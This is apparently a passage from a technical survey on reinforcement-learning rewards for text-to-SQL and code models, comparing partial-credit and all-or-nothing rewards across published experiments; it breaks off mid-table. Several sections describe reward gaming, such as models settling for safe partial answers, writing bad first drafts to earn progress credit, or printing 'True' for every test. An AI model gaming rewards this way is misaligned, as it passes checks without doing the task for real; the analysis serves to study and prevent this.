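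## Does partial credit train better SQL models than an all-or-nothing reward?

Models can game partial credit, but its extra signal might still train better models. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Yao and colleagues argue that an almost binary reward is sufficient and safer, while Papicchio and colleagues report that partial credit clearly helps small models. In the experiments that change only the reward, most differences are about two points or less and go in both directions. One gain from partial credit is much larger, but it disappears when the trainer scales the advantages differently.

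### A top score with a simple reward

Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, the model family of Yao and colleagues, learned from the fixed tiers, in which every wrong query that runs gets the same 0.1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 71.8 percent on BIRD's test set, which put it first among single models on the 2025 leaderboard. The versions with 14 and 7 billion parameters scored 70.0 and 68.5 percent. (The 81.67 percent that Dave and colleagues found a year later probably comes from a system that combines several models or steps.)

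This result shows that a model can reach the top without fine-grained partial credit, but the simple reward may not be the reason, because Yao and colleagues also improved many other parts of the training. The table shows their 32-billion-parameter model through three of these changes, apparently with the same reward throughout.

| Training | BIRD development set |
|---|---|
| Early version | 64.9% |
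| With fresh queries from the current model throughout training | 66.6% |
| Also starting from OmniSQL, a model already fine-tuned on SQL | 67.9% |
| Also with a better prompt | 70.5% |

The better prompt alone added 2.6 points, more than most of the differences between rewards in this section. Poor data lowered the score by about as much. Adding unfiltered questions written by a language model took an early version from 64.9 to 62.5 percent.

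The claim that finer rewards made models "lazy" comes from Yao and colleagues' short list of changes that brought no significant improvement, which also includes larger groups of rollouts and other prompts. They don't publish a table for the comparison or say which rewards and models they tested. The remark is a useful warning because they trained many such models, but readers can't check it or tell how large the effect was.

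In their closest comparison with another group's work, Yao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 14 billion parameters on BIRD questions alone, as Pourreza and colleagues had done with their six-part weighted sum. The model trained with fixed tiers scored 66.5 percent on BIRD's development set, against 64.2 percent for the one trained with the weighted sum, and 87.2 percent against 81.4 percent on Spider. However, Yao and colleagues also report that the same model scored 86.6 percent on Spider before any reinforcement learning. Training with the weighted sum may have lowered the Spider score by about five points, but more plausibly the two groups tested their models under different conditions. The groups also filtered their training questions differently.

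Papers test models so differently that most comparisons between them are useless for judging a reward. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters scores 47.6 percent on BIRD in the 2025 study by Papicchio and colleagues, 50.9 percent in Yao and colleagues' table, and 58.7 percent in Pourreza and colleagues' experiments, where another model had already selected the relevant part of the schema.

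In a second comparison by Yao and colleagues, starting from that 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed tiers reached 63.9 percent and the overlap reward of Papicchio and colleagues reached 56.1. The gap of almost eight points is misleading as evidence against partial credit and must come mostly from something else. Papicchio and colleagues had also trained the model with the execution match in place of the overlap score, and that version reached only 55.2 percent, so removing the partial credit made the result slightly worse in their setup.

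### Three rewards from the same starting model

Comparisons between groups are more informative when the models start from the same point. Three groups began with OmniSQL-7B and trained it on BIRD:

- Yao and colleagues used the fixed tiers.
- Hao and colleagues used their column average, in a system called PaVeRL-SQL.
- The developers of SQL-R1, another text-to-SQL model, used a reward that combines the execution match with components for syntax, format and length.

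In a majority vote, the model writes several queries for each question, and the most common result counts as its answer.

| Reward | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None (OmniSQL-7B) | 63.9% | 66.1% |
| Column average | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| Fixed tiers | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| SQL-R1's reward | – | 66.6% |

The column average and the fixed tiers differ by 0.4 points on single answers, or about six of the 1,534 questions. The majority votes are harder to compare because the other two groups used eight queries per vote, while Hao and colleagues tried between 8 and 128. They also seem to have picked their best models by scores on the test questions, which would slightly inflate the results.

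The column average ignores extra columns and wrongly combined rows, yet it nearly ties with the all-or-nothing reward. Either these flaws rarely matter on BIRD, or the denser signal roughly makes up for them. Hao and colleagues credit their reward with a significant gain, but they publish no run with an all-or-nothing reward, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

### Experiments that change only the reward

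Papicchio and colleagues wrote two different studies called *Think2SQL*, which appear as versions of the same preprint. Both compare rewards while keeping the data and starting model fixed.

In the 2025 study, Papicchio and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO on 9,007 BIRD questions, with 16 rollouts per question. The SQL score made up 85 percent of the reward, and the format of the answer made up the rest. They used either the execution match or their overlap score as the SQL score. They repeated the comparison with models they had first fine-tuned on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

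| Model | Execution match | Overlap score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.5 |
| 3B, fine-tuned first | 48.2% | 48.2% | 0 |
| 7B | 55.2% | 56.1% | +0.9 |
| 7B, fine-tuned first | 51.6% | 53.7% | +2.1 |

The overlap score was never worse in the four pairs, and on average it was 1.1 points better. This is a small difference for a test with 1,530 questions. If two models disagree on a fifth of them, a gap must exceed about 2.2 points to fall outside the usual 95 percent margin, and none of the four gaps does. The consistency of the results is some evidence for the overlap score, but there are only four pairs. Pourreza and colleagues found a similarly small gain from their partial components.

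The 2026 study used the newer Qwen3 models and compared five rewards on the 4-billion-parameter model. In the next table, the middle column uses the stricter, refined comparator. The last column uses BIRD's usual comparator and gives the size-weighted average over six benchmarks: BIRD, four versions of Spider, and EHRSQL, a set of questions about health records.

| Reward | BIRD | Six benchmarks |
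|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0% | 61.3% |
| Execution match | 54.5% | 63.1% |
| Overlap score | 55.8% | 67.0% |
| Fixed tiers | 56.3% | 66.4% |
| SQL-R1's reward | 57.0% | 66.1% |
| Gated score | 59.6% | 67.7% |

The gated score did best in both columns, and on BIRD it was 5.1 points ahead of the execution match. In the journal version of the study, Papicchio and colleagues conclude that their dense reward "significantly outperforms" binary signals and earlier rewards.

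Every reward with partial credit beat the execution match, but the amount of detail in the reward seems to matter less than giving wrong queries some credit at all. The plain overlap score separates wrong queries almost as finely as the gated score, yet on BIRD it did slightly worse than the fixed tiers, which give every wrong query that runs the same score. Over six benchmarks, it did slightly better than the tiers.

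The execution match run also looks unusually weak. It averaged 63.1 percent, while the same model reached 63.2 percent without any training when Papicchio and colleagues switched on its built-in reasoning mode. The size of the lead may therefore be due more to this one run than to the gated score.

### The scaling rule changes the winner

The comparison of five rewards used GRPO's usual division by the spread of each group's rewards. For three of those rewards, Papicchio and colleagues also trained models of three sizes with batch scaling and with no division. The table shows the results on BIRD, with each model's highest score in bold.

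| Model | Scaling | Execution match | Overlap score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Group (usual) | 54.5 | 55.8 | **59.6** |
| | Batch | 58.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| | None | 57.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| 8B | Group (usual) | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| | Batch | **58.8** | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| | None | 57.0 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | Group (usual) | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| | Batch | 61.4 | **61.5** | 61.0 |
| | None | 60.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

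At 4 billion parameters, batch scaling raises the execution match from 54.5 to 58.2 percent, slightly above the gated score under the same rule. Without division, the execution match is one point ahead. The gated score therefore has a large lead only with the usual division. The other benchmarks fit this pattern. Averaged equally across all six benchmarks, the gated score leads the execution match by 4.4 points with the usual division, but by only 0.4 with batch scaling and 0.3 with no division.

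A trainer can choose the scaling rule as well as the reward, so it makes sense to compare each reward's best result. The gated score leads by 1.4 points at 4 billion parameters, and the execution match leads by 1.0 at 8 billion. At 14 billion, the execution match and the overlap score are practically equal.

Papicchio and colleagues conclude that small models need dense rewards, and they recommend sparse ones from 8 billion parameters up. The averages over the three scaling rules partly support this. The gated score is 1.2 points above the execution match at 4 billion parameters, 0.5 below it at 8 billion and 1.2 below it at 14 billion. But the overlap score, which is also dense, is 0.4 to 0.8 points below the execution match at every size. So the evidence for partial credit in small models comes from the gated score, and mostly from a single run with it.

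One possible reason the usual division hurts execution match in the two smaller models is the credit for format, which the sparse reward in this study also seems to include. In a group where every query is wrong, the division would amplify a single formatting mistake just as it amplified the crash in the floor group. Another possible reason is that the division amplifies a lone success, which on BIRD may be a coincidence or a match with a faulty reference. Neither explanation has been tested here, and the second should apply to larger models too.

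Papicchio and colleagues used most of DAPO but left out its filter for groups with equal rewards, which also put the sparse reward at a disadvantage. With the filter, training on execution match would have wasted fewer groups.

### Could the differences be luck?

In Rai and colleagues' hidden-database experiments, two runs that differed only in random seed ended up seven points apart. Both *Think2SQL* studies fixed the seed at 42 and trained one model per setting. The 2026 study gives a margin for each score, such as 59.6 ± 0.3, but this comes from testing the same trained model three times. It measures how much that model's answers vary, not how much the score would change if the model were trained again.

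In the table above, the gated score has the highest of the nine results at 4 billion parameters, at 59.6 percent, and execution match has the lowest, at 54.5 percent. If the nine models differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, the best and the worst would still be about five points apart on average. Nobody has measured the standard deviation for this setup, but 1.7 points wouldn't be surprising, so the largest gap in the study is not strong evidence that either the reward or the scaling rule matters.

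Results on EHRSQL suggest that training runs can vary a lot. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the gated score reached 38.5 percent with the usual division but only 29.5 percent with batch scaling, below its 32.4 percent before training. On BIRD, the same two runs differ by only one point. It is hard to see why the scaling rule would matter so much for questions about health records and so little for other questions.

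Papicchio and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with the gated score on smaller parts of the data.

| Share of the training data | BIRD |
|---|---|
| All | 59.6% |
| Half | 58.4% |
| A quarter | 57.6% |
| An eighth | 55.8% |
| A sixteenth | 52.2% |

With the usual division, training with the execution match on all the data (54.5 percent) did worse than training with the gated score on an eighth of it. Taken literally, this means partial credit would be worth more than eight times as much data. Compared with the batch-scaled execution match (58.2 percent), partial credit would be worth about twice as much data. The second estimate is more plausible, but both depend on single runs.

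The steady decline in this table suggests that the gated score's 59.6 percent wasn't a fluke, since large random differences between runs would probably have disturbed the order. The 54.5 percent for execution match seems more doubtful. The starting point can matter even more than the choice of reward. When Papicchio and colleagues began the same training with the model's reasoning mode switched on, it finished at 49.2 percent, about ten points lower.

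### Does partial credit help when success is rare?

In theory, partial credit should help weak models and hard questions most, because more of their groups contain no correct rollout. Even with 16 rollouts per question, 19 percent of groups have no correct rollout when the success rate is 10 percent, and 85 percent have none when it is 1 percent.

To test this for weak models, the next table orders the models in both *Think2SQL* studies by their accuracy on BIRD before training. It shows the gain from partial credit over the execution match, always with the usual division.

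| Model | Before training | Overlap score | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 38.2% | +1.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.6% | +0.9 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.0% | +1.3 | +5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | +2.1 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 55.2% | +0.2 | −2.3 |

The results for the gated score fit the prediction. For the overlap score, the only result that fits is that the strongest model gains least. Rare success is a doubtful explanation even for the gated score's results, because the three Qwen3 models start within about six points of each other. The smallest probably doesn't face many more all-wrong groups than the largest, and it would take a big difference to turn a gain of 5.1 points into a loss of 2.3. Counting the groups with no correct rollout would be the most direct test, but the studies don't report that number. Larger models may instead be better at finding shortcuts, as Papicchio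 and colleagues suspect, or the trend may be partly luck.

The weakest models would be a much better test of partial credit. In the 2025 study, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 8.9 percent of the BIRD questions before training and 25.4 percent after training with the overlap score. The version with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 27.5 to 44.2 percent. Both gained about 17 points, compared with 8.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But Papicchio and colleagues didn't train the two smallest models with the execution match, so it's unclear how much of their gain came from partial credit. Smaller models also gain more from the execution match alone, which added 10.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 7.6 at 7 billion.

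The 2025 study divides its BIRD results by difficulty, so hard questions can be examined separately. The table shows how many points the overlap score gained over the execution match.

| Model | Simple (924 questions) | Medium (461) | Challenging (143) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | +0.5 | +2.2 | +6.3 |
| 3B, fine-tuned first | +0.4 | +0.2 | −3.8 |
| 7B | +0.9 | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| 7B, fine-tuned first | +1.2 | +2.0 | +8.4 |
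| Average | +0.8 | +1.6 | +2.2 |

The average gains rise with difficulty, as the theory predicts. But the gains on challenging questions range from −3.8 to +8.4 points, and there are only 143 such questions, so each counts for 0.7 points. The evidence from medium questions is a little stronger, since the overlap score did better on them in all four comparisons. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how often a model succeeds. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.6 percent of the challenging questions, so for many of them a group of 16 rollouts may well have contained a correct one.

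Partial credit should also matter more in the groups of two that Kulkarni and Srikumar used. Their two models were about the same size but differed widely in starting accuracy. The weaker one, SQLCoder-7B, gained 18.3 points, while CodeGemma-7B barely improved. SQLCoder gained 11.5 points on easy questions, 17.4 on medium ones and 14.3 on hard ones, where its accuracy more than doubled from 13.3 to 27.5 percent.

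This is consistent with partial credit helping weak models, but the experiment has no run with an all-or-nothing reward. The gain could also come from the reward's crash penalty or its large bonus for a correct answer. The numbers of crashes and wrong answers give some idea of what each model learned.

| | SQLCoder before | SQLCoder after | CodeGemma before | CodeGemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
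| Correct | 31.5% | 49.8% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Runs but is wrong | 43.1% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 45.9% |
| Crashes | 25.4% | 14.7% | 11.1% | 4.5% |

SQLCoder learned to avoid both crashes and wrong answers. The reward also made CodeGemma's queries crash much less often, which was the easiest improvement to make. But the share of its queries that ran and returned a wrong answer grew by almost the same amount, so the number of correct answers stayed about the same.

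## How should credit be given when a query is built in several steps?

The examples so far have mostly involved a model that writes one query and receives one score for it. Many newer systems work in steps: the model selects tables and columns, writes a draft, runs it, reads the result and revises. GRPO gives every token in such a rollout the same advantage. If a model writes Q5, then Q3, then the correct Q1, training reinforces the text of Q5 as strongly as that of Q1. If the last draft is wrong, a good earlier revision gets no credit of its own.

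A trainer can instead reward each step. A program can compare the selected tables and columns with those in the reference query, score every draft with the measures from earlier sections, or score parts of a single query. In Reward-SQL, which Zhang, Fan and colleagues published in 2025, the model builds a query as a chain of views, or named temporary tables. For the shop question, the first view might list the IDs of customers who ordered in 2025, and the second might look up their names and cities. The dataset has no reference results for these views, so a second neural network, called a process reward model, has to score them. The model being trained can exploit such a network more easily than fixed rules. *Progress-SQL* lists Reward-SQL at 59.7 percent on BIRD, behind several systems that reward only the finished query, although figures from different papers are hard to compare.

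### Paying for improvement

Rewarding each draft with its overlap score can give a model as much for repeating a partly right query as for improving it. In the complete reward from the section on combining components, the overlap is 0.33 for Q5 and 0.67 for Q3, and it would be 1 for a correct query such as Q1. A model that moves from Q5 to Q3 to Q1 would therefore receive 2.00 points in total, the same as a model that writes Q3 three times.

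Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way around this in 1999, called potential-based shaping. It pays for the change in a score and not for the score itself. Every state of the work has a potential Φ, here the overlap of the current draft. Moving from state t to state t + 1 pays

Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ

where γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. Over T steps, the discounted payments add up to

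(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

All the potentials between the first and the last cancel. If the potential after submission is 0 whatever the model submitted, the extra rewards add up to −Φ₀. Φ₀ is the potential before the first draft, so it is the same for every rollout on a question. Adding this constant to each rollout's ordinary reward doesn't change which policy is best.

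The table works this out for the three drafts with γ = 0.9. The potential is 0 before the first draft and after submission.

| Step | Payment | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No draft → Q5 | 0.9 × 0.33 − 0 = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Q5 → Q3 | 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Q3 → Q1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.67 = 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Q1 → submitted | 0 − 1 = −1.00 | −0.73 |
| Total | | 0 |

A model that submits Q3 also ends up with 0, because it receives 0.30 and 0.24 and then loses 0.54. The two rollouts differ only in the ordinary reward for the final query, which is 1 for Q1 and 0 for Q3.

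### Credit that the model keeps

The guarantee fails without the last shaping reward, even though that reward looks harsh because it cancels everything the model earned in earlier steps. If it were left out, then with γ = 1 the remaining shaping rewards would add up to the overlap of the final draft, so rewarding each improvement would be the same as giving partial credit at the end.

Suppose the model has written Q3 and can revise it once more. The revision produces Q1 with probability p and otherwise produces Q6, which has no overlap. If the model keeps its partial credit, submitting Q3 earns 0.67. A successful revision earns 2 points, 1 for the overlap and 1 for the correct result, so revising is better only if p is above one third. If the partial credit is subtracted at the end, Q3 earns 0 and the revision earns p on average, so revising is better however small p is. Letting the model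 keep partial credit therefore encourages the safe answers described in the section on gaming.

Shaping has no effect on GRPO's usual advantages, though, because it adds the same constant to every rollout's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. In a group of eight wrong rollouts, each still has an advantage of zero. Shaping is more useful in algorithms that estimate a value for each intermediate state, as Proximal Policy Optimization does with its second network, because these can credit a good revision as soon as it happens. With GRPO's usual advantages, a trainer has to choose between shaping's guarantee and a signal from groups that contain no correct query, and the published SQL systems choose the signal.

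### Charging for steps backward

*SQL-ASTRA* gives every draft its column-set score, which is 0.10 for Q5, 0.20 for Q3 and 1 for Q1. An improvement earns the size of the gain, but a decline is penalized by 1.5 times the drop. At the end, the program combines these amounts into a single trajectory reward. Moving from Q5 through Q3 to Q1 earns 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90. Going from Q3 to Q5 and back loses 0.15 and then earns 0.10, for a net loss of 0.05.

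A small penalty per turn is enough to discourage a model from going in circles, even when gains and losses count equally. The rewards for the steps in a circle then cancel out, so any penalty makes the total negative. SQL-ASTRA has such a penalty, but it also argues that losses must count for more than gains to prevent circling. Its proof, based on stability theory, shows only that a circle lowers the total reward when losses are weighted this way.

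The asymmetry also penalizes useful exploratory queries. A model that has written Q3 might run `SELECT DISTINCT year FROM orders` to see how the database stores years. That result matches no column of the reference, so the score falls from 0.20 to 0. Even if the model immediately returns to Q3, it has lost 0.10.

SQL-ASTRA's experiments separate the parts of the method fairly well. They all start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and use BIRD's training questions.

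| Training | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|
| One query, all-or-nothing score | 58.5% | 79.2% |
| One query, column score | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Several drafts, all-or-nothing score | 61.1% | 80.7% |
| Several drafts, column score | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| Several drafts, all-or-nothing score, trajectory reward | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Several drafts, column score, trajectory reward | 64.2% | 82.9% |
| The same, with gains and losses counted equally | 60.1% | 80.2% |

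The abstract reports a gain of 5 percent over GRPO with a binary reward, which compares the full method with the first row, a difference of 5.7 points on BIRD. Letting the model run and revise its drafts accounts for 2.6 of those points, with the scoring unchanged. Adding the trajectory reward gains 2.5 points with the all-or-nothing score and 1.7 with the column score. Partial credit adds the least, at 0.9 points with one query, 1.4 with several drafts and 0.6 once the trajectory reward is in place. These gains are about as small as those in the single-query experiments of the previous section. Working in several steps roughly doubled the training time.

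The last row, where gains and losses count equally, is puzzling. SQL-ASTRA reports that the model began to repeat itself in this run. But with equal weights, the rewards for each turn should add up to the score of the last draft, apart from details such as the penalty per turn. The run should therefore have finished close to the 62.5 percent for several drafts with the column score, yet it finished 2.4 points lower. Either the implementation differs from the description, or two similar runs can easily differ by that much, in which case the 1.7 points attributed to the trajectory reward could also be due to chance.

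### Comparing the first draft with the last

*Progress-SQL* gives the model up to four turns. After each wrong draft, a program compares the draft with the reference query and tells the model which clauses are at fault, for instance that a join is missing. The model gets this help only during training, and at test time it has to write its query in one go. The reward for a rollout is a sum of four parts:

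- 0.5 for the right format
- 0.5 if the first and last drafts both run, 0.25 if only the last one does, and −0.25 if only the first one does
- 2 points for a correct query on the first turn, 1 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 0.25 on the fourth
- the gain in similarity to the reference query's structure and wording between the first draft and the last, or −0.25 if there is no gain

The fourth part resembles potential-based shaping but uses the wrong starting potential. In shaping, every rollout starts from the same potential, whereas here it starts from the potential of the first draft. The model writes that draft itself, so a worse one leaves more room for improvement.

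Taken literally, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 − 0.25 = 2.75 points to a rollout whose first query is correct, with the 0.25 deducted because a single draft shows no gain. A rollout whose queries all run and whose second draft is correct earns 2 points plus the gain. It scores higher only if the gain is above 0.75, which requires a first draft with almost nothing in common with the reference. If late answers earned the same 2 points as early ones, the second rollout would get 3 points plus the gain, so getting the first draft wrong would always lead to a higher score.

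Progress-SQL also tested the reward without the reduction for late answers. Accuracy on BIRD fell from 64.3 to 47.5 percent, below the model's 52.3 percent before training. The paper explains that the model came to rely on the feedback and neglected its first attempt. The formula suggests that the reward even encouraged bad first attempts.

Measuring progress by wording also counts the step from Q3 to Q1 as a decline and deducts 0.25 points, because Q1's subquery looks less like the reference than Q3's join does. A rollout that moves from Q5 to Q6 and stays there earns roughly 1.7 to 1.8 points, because Q6 is almost a copy of the reference. The correct route from Q5 through Q3 to Q1 earns less than 1.7. The feedback can't help correct Q6 either, because the structural comparison ignores the year.

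The full method still beat ordinary single-query training, by 64.3 to 61.2 percent on BIRD and 87.1 to 84.8 percent on Spider's development set. But the single-query run lacked extra drafts and feedback as well as the progress reward. In SQL-ASTRA's experiments, extra drafts alone added 2.6 points on BIRD, so they could account for most of the 3.1-point gain here. A run with several drafts and feedback, but a reward only for the final query, would have isolated the progress reward's effect.

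### Paying for the right tables and columns

Researchers have studied schema selection more closely than any other step, partly because the reference query already shows which tables and columns to select. *TRUST-SQL* computes two advantages for each rollout. One comes from the final query and applies to every token. The other comes from the schema reward and applies only to the tokens up to the point where the model proposes its tables and columns, so it can't reinforce or discourage the SQL that follows.

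As described in the section on gaming, this schema reward helped only behind a gate that withholds it when the final query is wrong. TRUST-SQL also tried a graded version behind the same gate. Only a proposal with every table and column in the reference query earned credit, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 depending on how many unnecessary items it included. This version reached 64.0 percent, against 64.5 for the all-or-nothing one, so the gate mattered far more than whether the reward was graded. No run used graded credit without the gate, so the experiment can't show whether partial schema credit helps in rollouts that end in a wrong query.

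Using separate advantages also improved accuracy. When TRUST-SQL simply added the schema reward to the final one, accuracy was 58.7 percent, below the 60.9 percent it reached with no schema reward. Separate advantages raised accuracy to 64.5 percent. TRUST-SQL reports this as a 9.9 percent relative improvement over standard GRPO, which is the 58.7 percent result. The gain over leaving out the schema reward is 3.6 points.

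In ACE-SQL, by Chen and colleagues, one model acts first as a retriever, which selects columns, and then as a generator, which writes a query while seeing only those columns. The retriever's target is the set of columns that the model's own successful queries have used most often, rather than the set in the reference query, because between 19 and 42 percent of correct predictions, depending on the model and the difficulty, used different columns from the reference.

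The sparse version of the reward pays only for an exact match with the target. The dense version is

coverage − 0.5 × noise

where coverage is the share of a successful query's columns that the retriever selected (the program takes the best match among all such queries), and noise is the share of selected columns that no successful query has used. Suppose that every successful query for the shop question used the same five columns as the reference. A selection that leaves out the year then scores 0.80, although the generator can't write a correct query without it. Selecting all seven columns in the database scores 0.86.

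Chen and colleagues tested the retriever separately by passing the columns it retrieved to another model, OmniSQL-7B, and measuring how many of the resulting queries were correct.

| Training | Full system, BIRD | Retriever with OmniSQL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Sparse retriever reward | 65.3% | 64.2% |
| Dense retriever reward | 62.1% | 62.3% |

The dense reward improved the retriever by 0.8 points, compared with 2.7 for the sparse one, but made the full system 1.5 points worse than before. So it evidently damaged the model's ability to write queries. Chen and colleagues suggest that the retriever may have converged on selections like the one without the year, or that its updates may have outweighed the generator's, which were about half as large for much of the training.

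GRPO's normalization could produce such an imbalance, because it gives a full-strength update to every group with unequal rewards. The retriever's dense scores differ in almost every group, whereas the generator's all-or-nothing scores are often all equal, so more of the retriever's groups update the shared parameters. ACE-SQL uses PCGrad, which removes the part of one role's update that directly opposes the other's. This corrects the direction of the updates but not the imbalance in their size.

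DualSQL, the system for which Chen and colleagues at Ohio State and Google developed robust execution match, gives partial credit for schema selection whether or not the final query is correct. A perfect selection earns 1. A selection with everything necessary plus some extras earns 0.9, and this falls only when more than four fifths of the selected items are unnecessary. One that has the right tables but lacks a column earns 0.7, and anything else earns half its F1 score. For the shop question, leaving out the year earns 0.7 and selecting the whole schema earns 0.9.

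Although this reward looks easy to game by selecting extra columns, DualSQL did not learn to do so, since 93 percent of the items it selected were necessary. On BIRD's development set, the trained model found every necessary item for 65.8 percent of questions. Even if all those selections were perfect, its average reward would be at most 0.658 × 1 + 0.342 × 0.7, or just under 0.90. A model that always added enough extra columns to miss nothing could get 0.90 more easily. A model may therefore never learn an exploit that its reward formula allows, at least if it behaves better than that when training starts.

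DualSQL, trained both to select columns and to write SQL, scored 71.1 percent on BIRD, compared with 69.6 percent for a version trained only to write SQL. When both were given a perfect schema, DualSQL still led by 0.8 points, which suggests that learning to select columns also made it slightly better at writing queries. But the paper did not test an all-or-nothing schema reward, so it shows only that a model trained with partial schema credit can score well.

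### Why do the results differ?

The table lists the schema rewards together. Only figures within the same system are comparable.

| Schema reward | Paid if the final query is wrong? | Partial credit? | BIRD | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-SQL, exact match | Yes | No | 52.7% | 60.9% without a schema reward |
| TRUST-SQL, exact match with gate | No | No | 64.5% | 60.9% |
| TRUST-SQL, graded with gate | No | Yes | 64.0% | 60.9% |
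| ACE-SQL, exact match | Yes | No | 65.3% | 63.6% before reinforcement learning |
| ACE-SQL, coverage minus noise | Yes | Yes | 62.1% | 63.6% |
| DualSQL, graded | Yes | Yes | 71.1% | 69.6% trained on SQL alone |

The gate can't be the whole explanation, because ACE-SQL's exact-match reward works without one. In TRUST-SQL, exploring the schema and writing the query share a limited number of turns, so a model can pursue the schema reward and leave fewer turns for the query. The ungated reward did lead to longer exploration. ACE-SQL's retriever gives a single answer, so it can't use up the generator's turns. The retriever's target also comes from queries that passed, which ties its credit indirectly to success. When Chen and colleagues used the reference query's columns as the target instead, the system scored 0.6 points lower.

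Dominance by one component would explain the damage from ACE-SQL's dense reward and the collapse in TRUST-SQL's accuracy when the schema reward had too much weight. But DualSQL should suffer from the same imbalance, since it combines a graded schema reward with an all-or-nothing reward for correct SQL in one shared model, yet its two tasks appear to help each other. ACE-SQL's evidence is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues show the ratio of the two updates only for the dense reward, and they didn't try scaling down the retriever's updates. That test would have shown whether the size of the updates or the content of the reward caused the damage.

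The two systems also differ in what happens to an incomplete selection afterward, which may matter just as much. ACE-SQL's generator receives only the selected columns, so one missing column usually makes a correct query impossible. DualSQL's generator can search the database again. Although its schema step missed something for about a third of the questions, a manual check traced only 15.3 percent of the system's errors to the wrong tables or columns. An almost complete selection is therefore quite useful in DualSQL but often useless in ACE-SQL, where a reward of 0.80 for leaving out the year is misleading.

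This suggests a rule for any intermediate step, though nobody has tested it directly. If the next step can repair what is missing, partial credit for an incomplete result is reasonable. If it can't, the reward should be zero until the result contains everything the next step needs, and then depend only on what the result contains beyond that, as in TRUST-SQL's graded reward.

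## Do the same designs work for code, data extraction and tool calls?

Programs, extracted data and tool calls can also be partly right, and trainers score them with reward components much like those for SQL. Partial credit brought no lasting gain in the most careful comparison for code, but it helped in most comparisons for tool calls. For data extraction, there seems to be no direct test of partial credit against an all-or-nothing reward.

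### Code: the share of tests passed

A programming problem usually comes with unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. The all-or-nothing reward gives credit only if the program passes every test. Partial credit is usually the test fraction, the number of tests passed divided by the total.

Earlier work scored programs in tiers. *CodeRL* (2022) gave −1 to a program that doesn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashes, −0.3 to one that fails any test and +1 to one that passes them all. A program that fails one test out of 20 therefore scores the same as one that fails all 20. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) combines tiers with the fraction of tests passed. A program gets 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The fraction of tests passed contributes up to another 0.4.

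Suppose the shop needs a program that prints whether a given customer ordered in 2025. Six tests check the program, one per customer. The tests for Eli and Fay expect "False", and the other four expect "True".

| Program | Test fraction | CodeRL | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| Prints "True" for everyone | 0.67 | −0.3 | 0.87 |
| Looks for orders in any year | 0.67 | −0.3 | 0.87 |
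| Looks for orders in 2015 | 0.33 | −0.3 | 0.73 |
| Crashes | 0 | −0.6 | 0.20 |

The second program doesn't read the orders, yet it scores the same as the program that only lacks the date condition and higher than the one with a single wrong digit. When a test has only two possible answers, a program that always prints the more common one passes at least half the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which ranks programs by how many model-written tests they pass, also warns that these rankings can fail on tasks with two possible outputs. A trainer could pair each "True" test with a "False" test and give credit only when the program passes both. The second program would then score 0, but so would the two nearly correct programs.

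Tests also differ in difficulty. If a problem has 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones, a program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.90, while a program that passes all the hard tests but fails 15 easy ones because of a small bug scores 0.85. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that easy tests far outnumber hard ones in most test suites. If a test counts as easy when Qwen3-8B passes it over 80 percent of the time, then more than nine tenths of the tests were easy for 53 percent of the problems in TACO, a collection of programming problems.

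They argue that easy tests dominate the group's average reward through sheer numbers. This needs a qualification. If pᵢⱼ is 1 when rollout i passes test j and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is the weight of the test and ρⱼ is the share of rollouts that pass it, then the reward minus the group's mean is

Σⱼ wⱼ × (pᵢⱼ − ρⱼ)

Tests that every rollout passes contribute nothing to this sum, however many there are. The distortion comes from sets of easy tests where, as in the example, most rollouts pass every test and a few fail every test.

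Wang, Liu and colleagues divide each test's weight by the number of tests with a similar pass rate, then raise the weight of tests that few rollouts pass. The first correction alone gives the 90 easy tests the same total weight as the 10 hard ones. The two programs then score about 0.50 and 0.92, which reverses their ranking.

### Does the test fraction train better programmers?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, changed only the reward. They trained on 3,521 problems with 16 rollouts each and tested on 403 others. Besides GRPO, they used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the spread. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

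| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing | One attempt, test fraction | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing | 16 attempts, test fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
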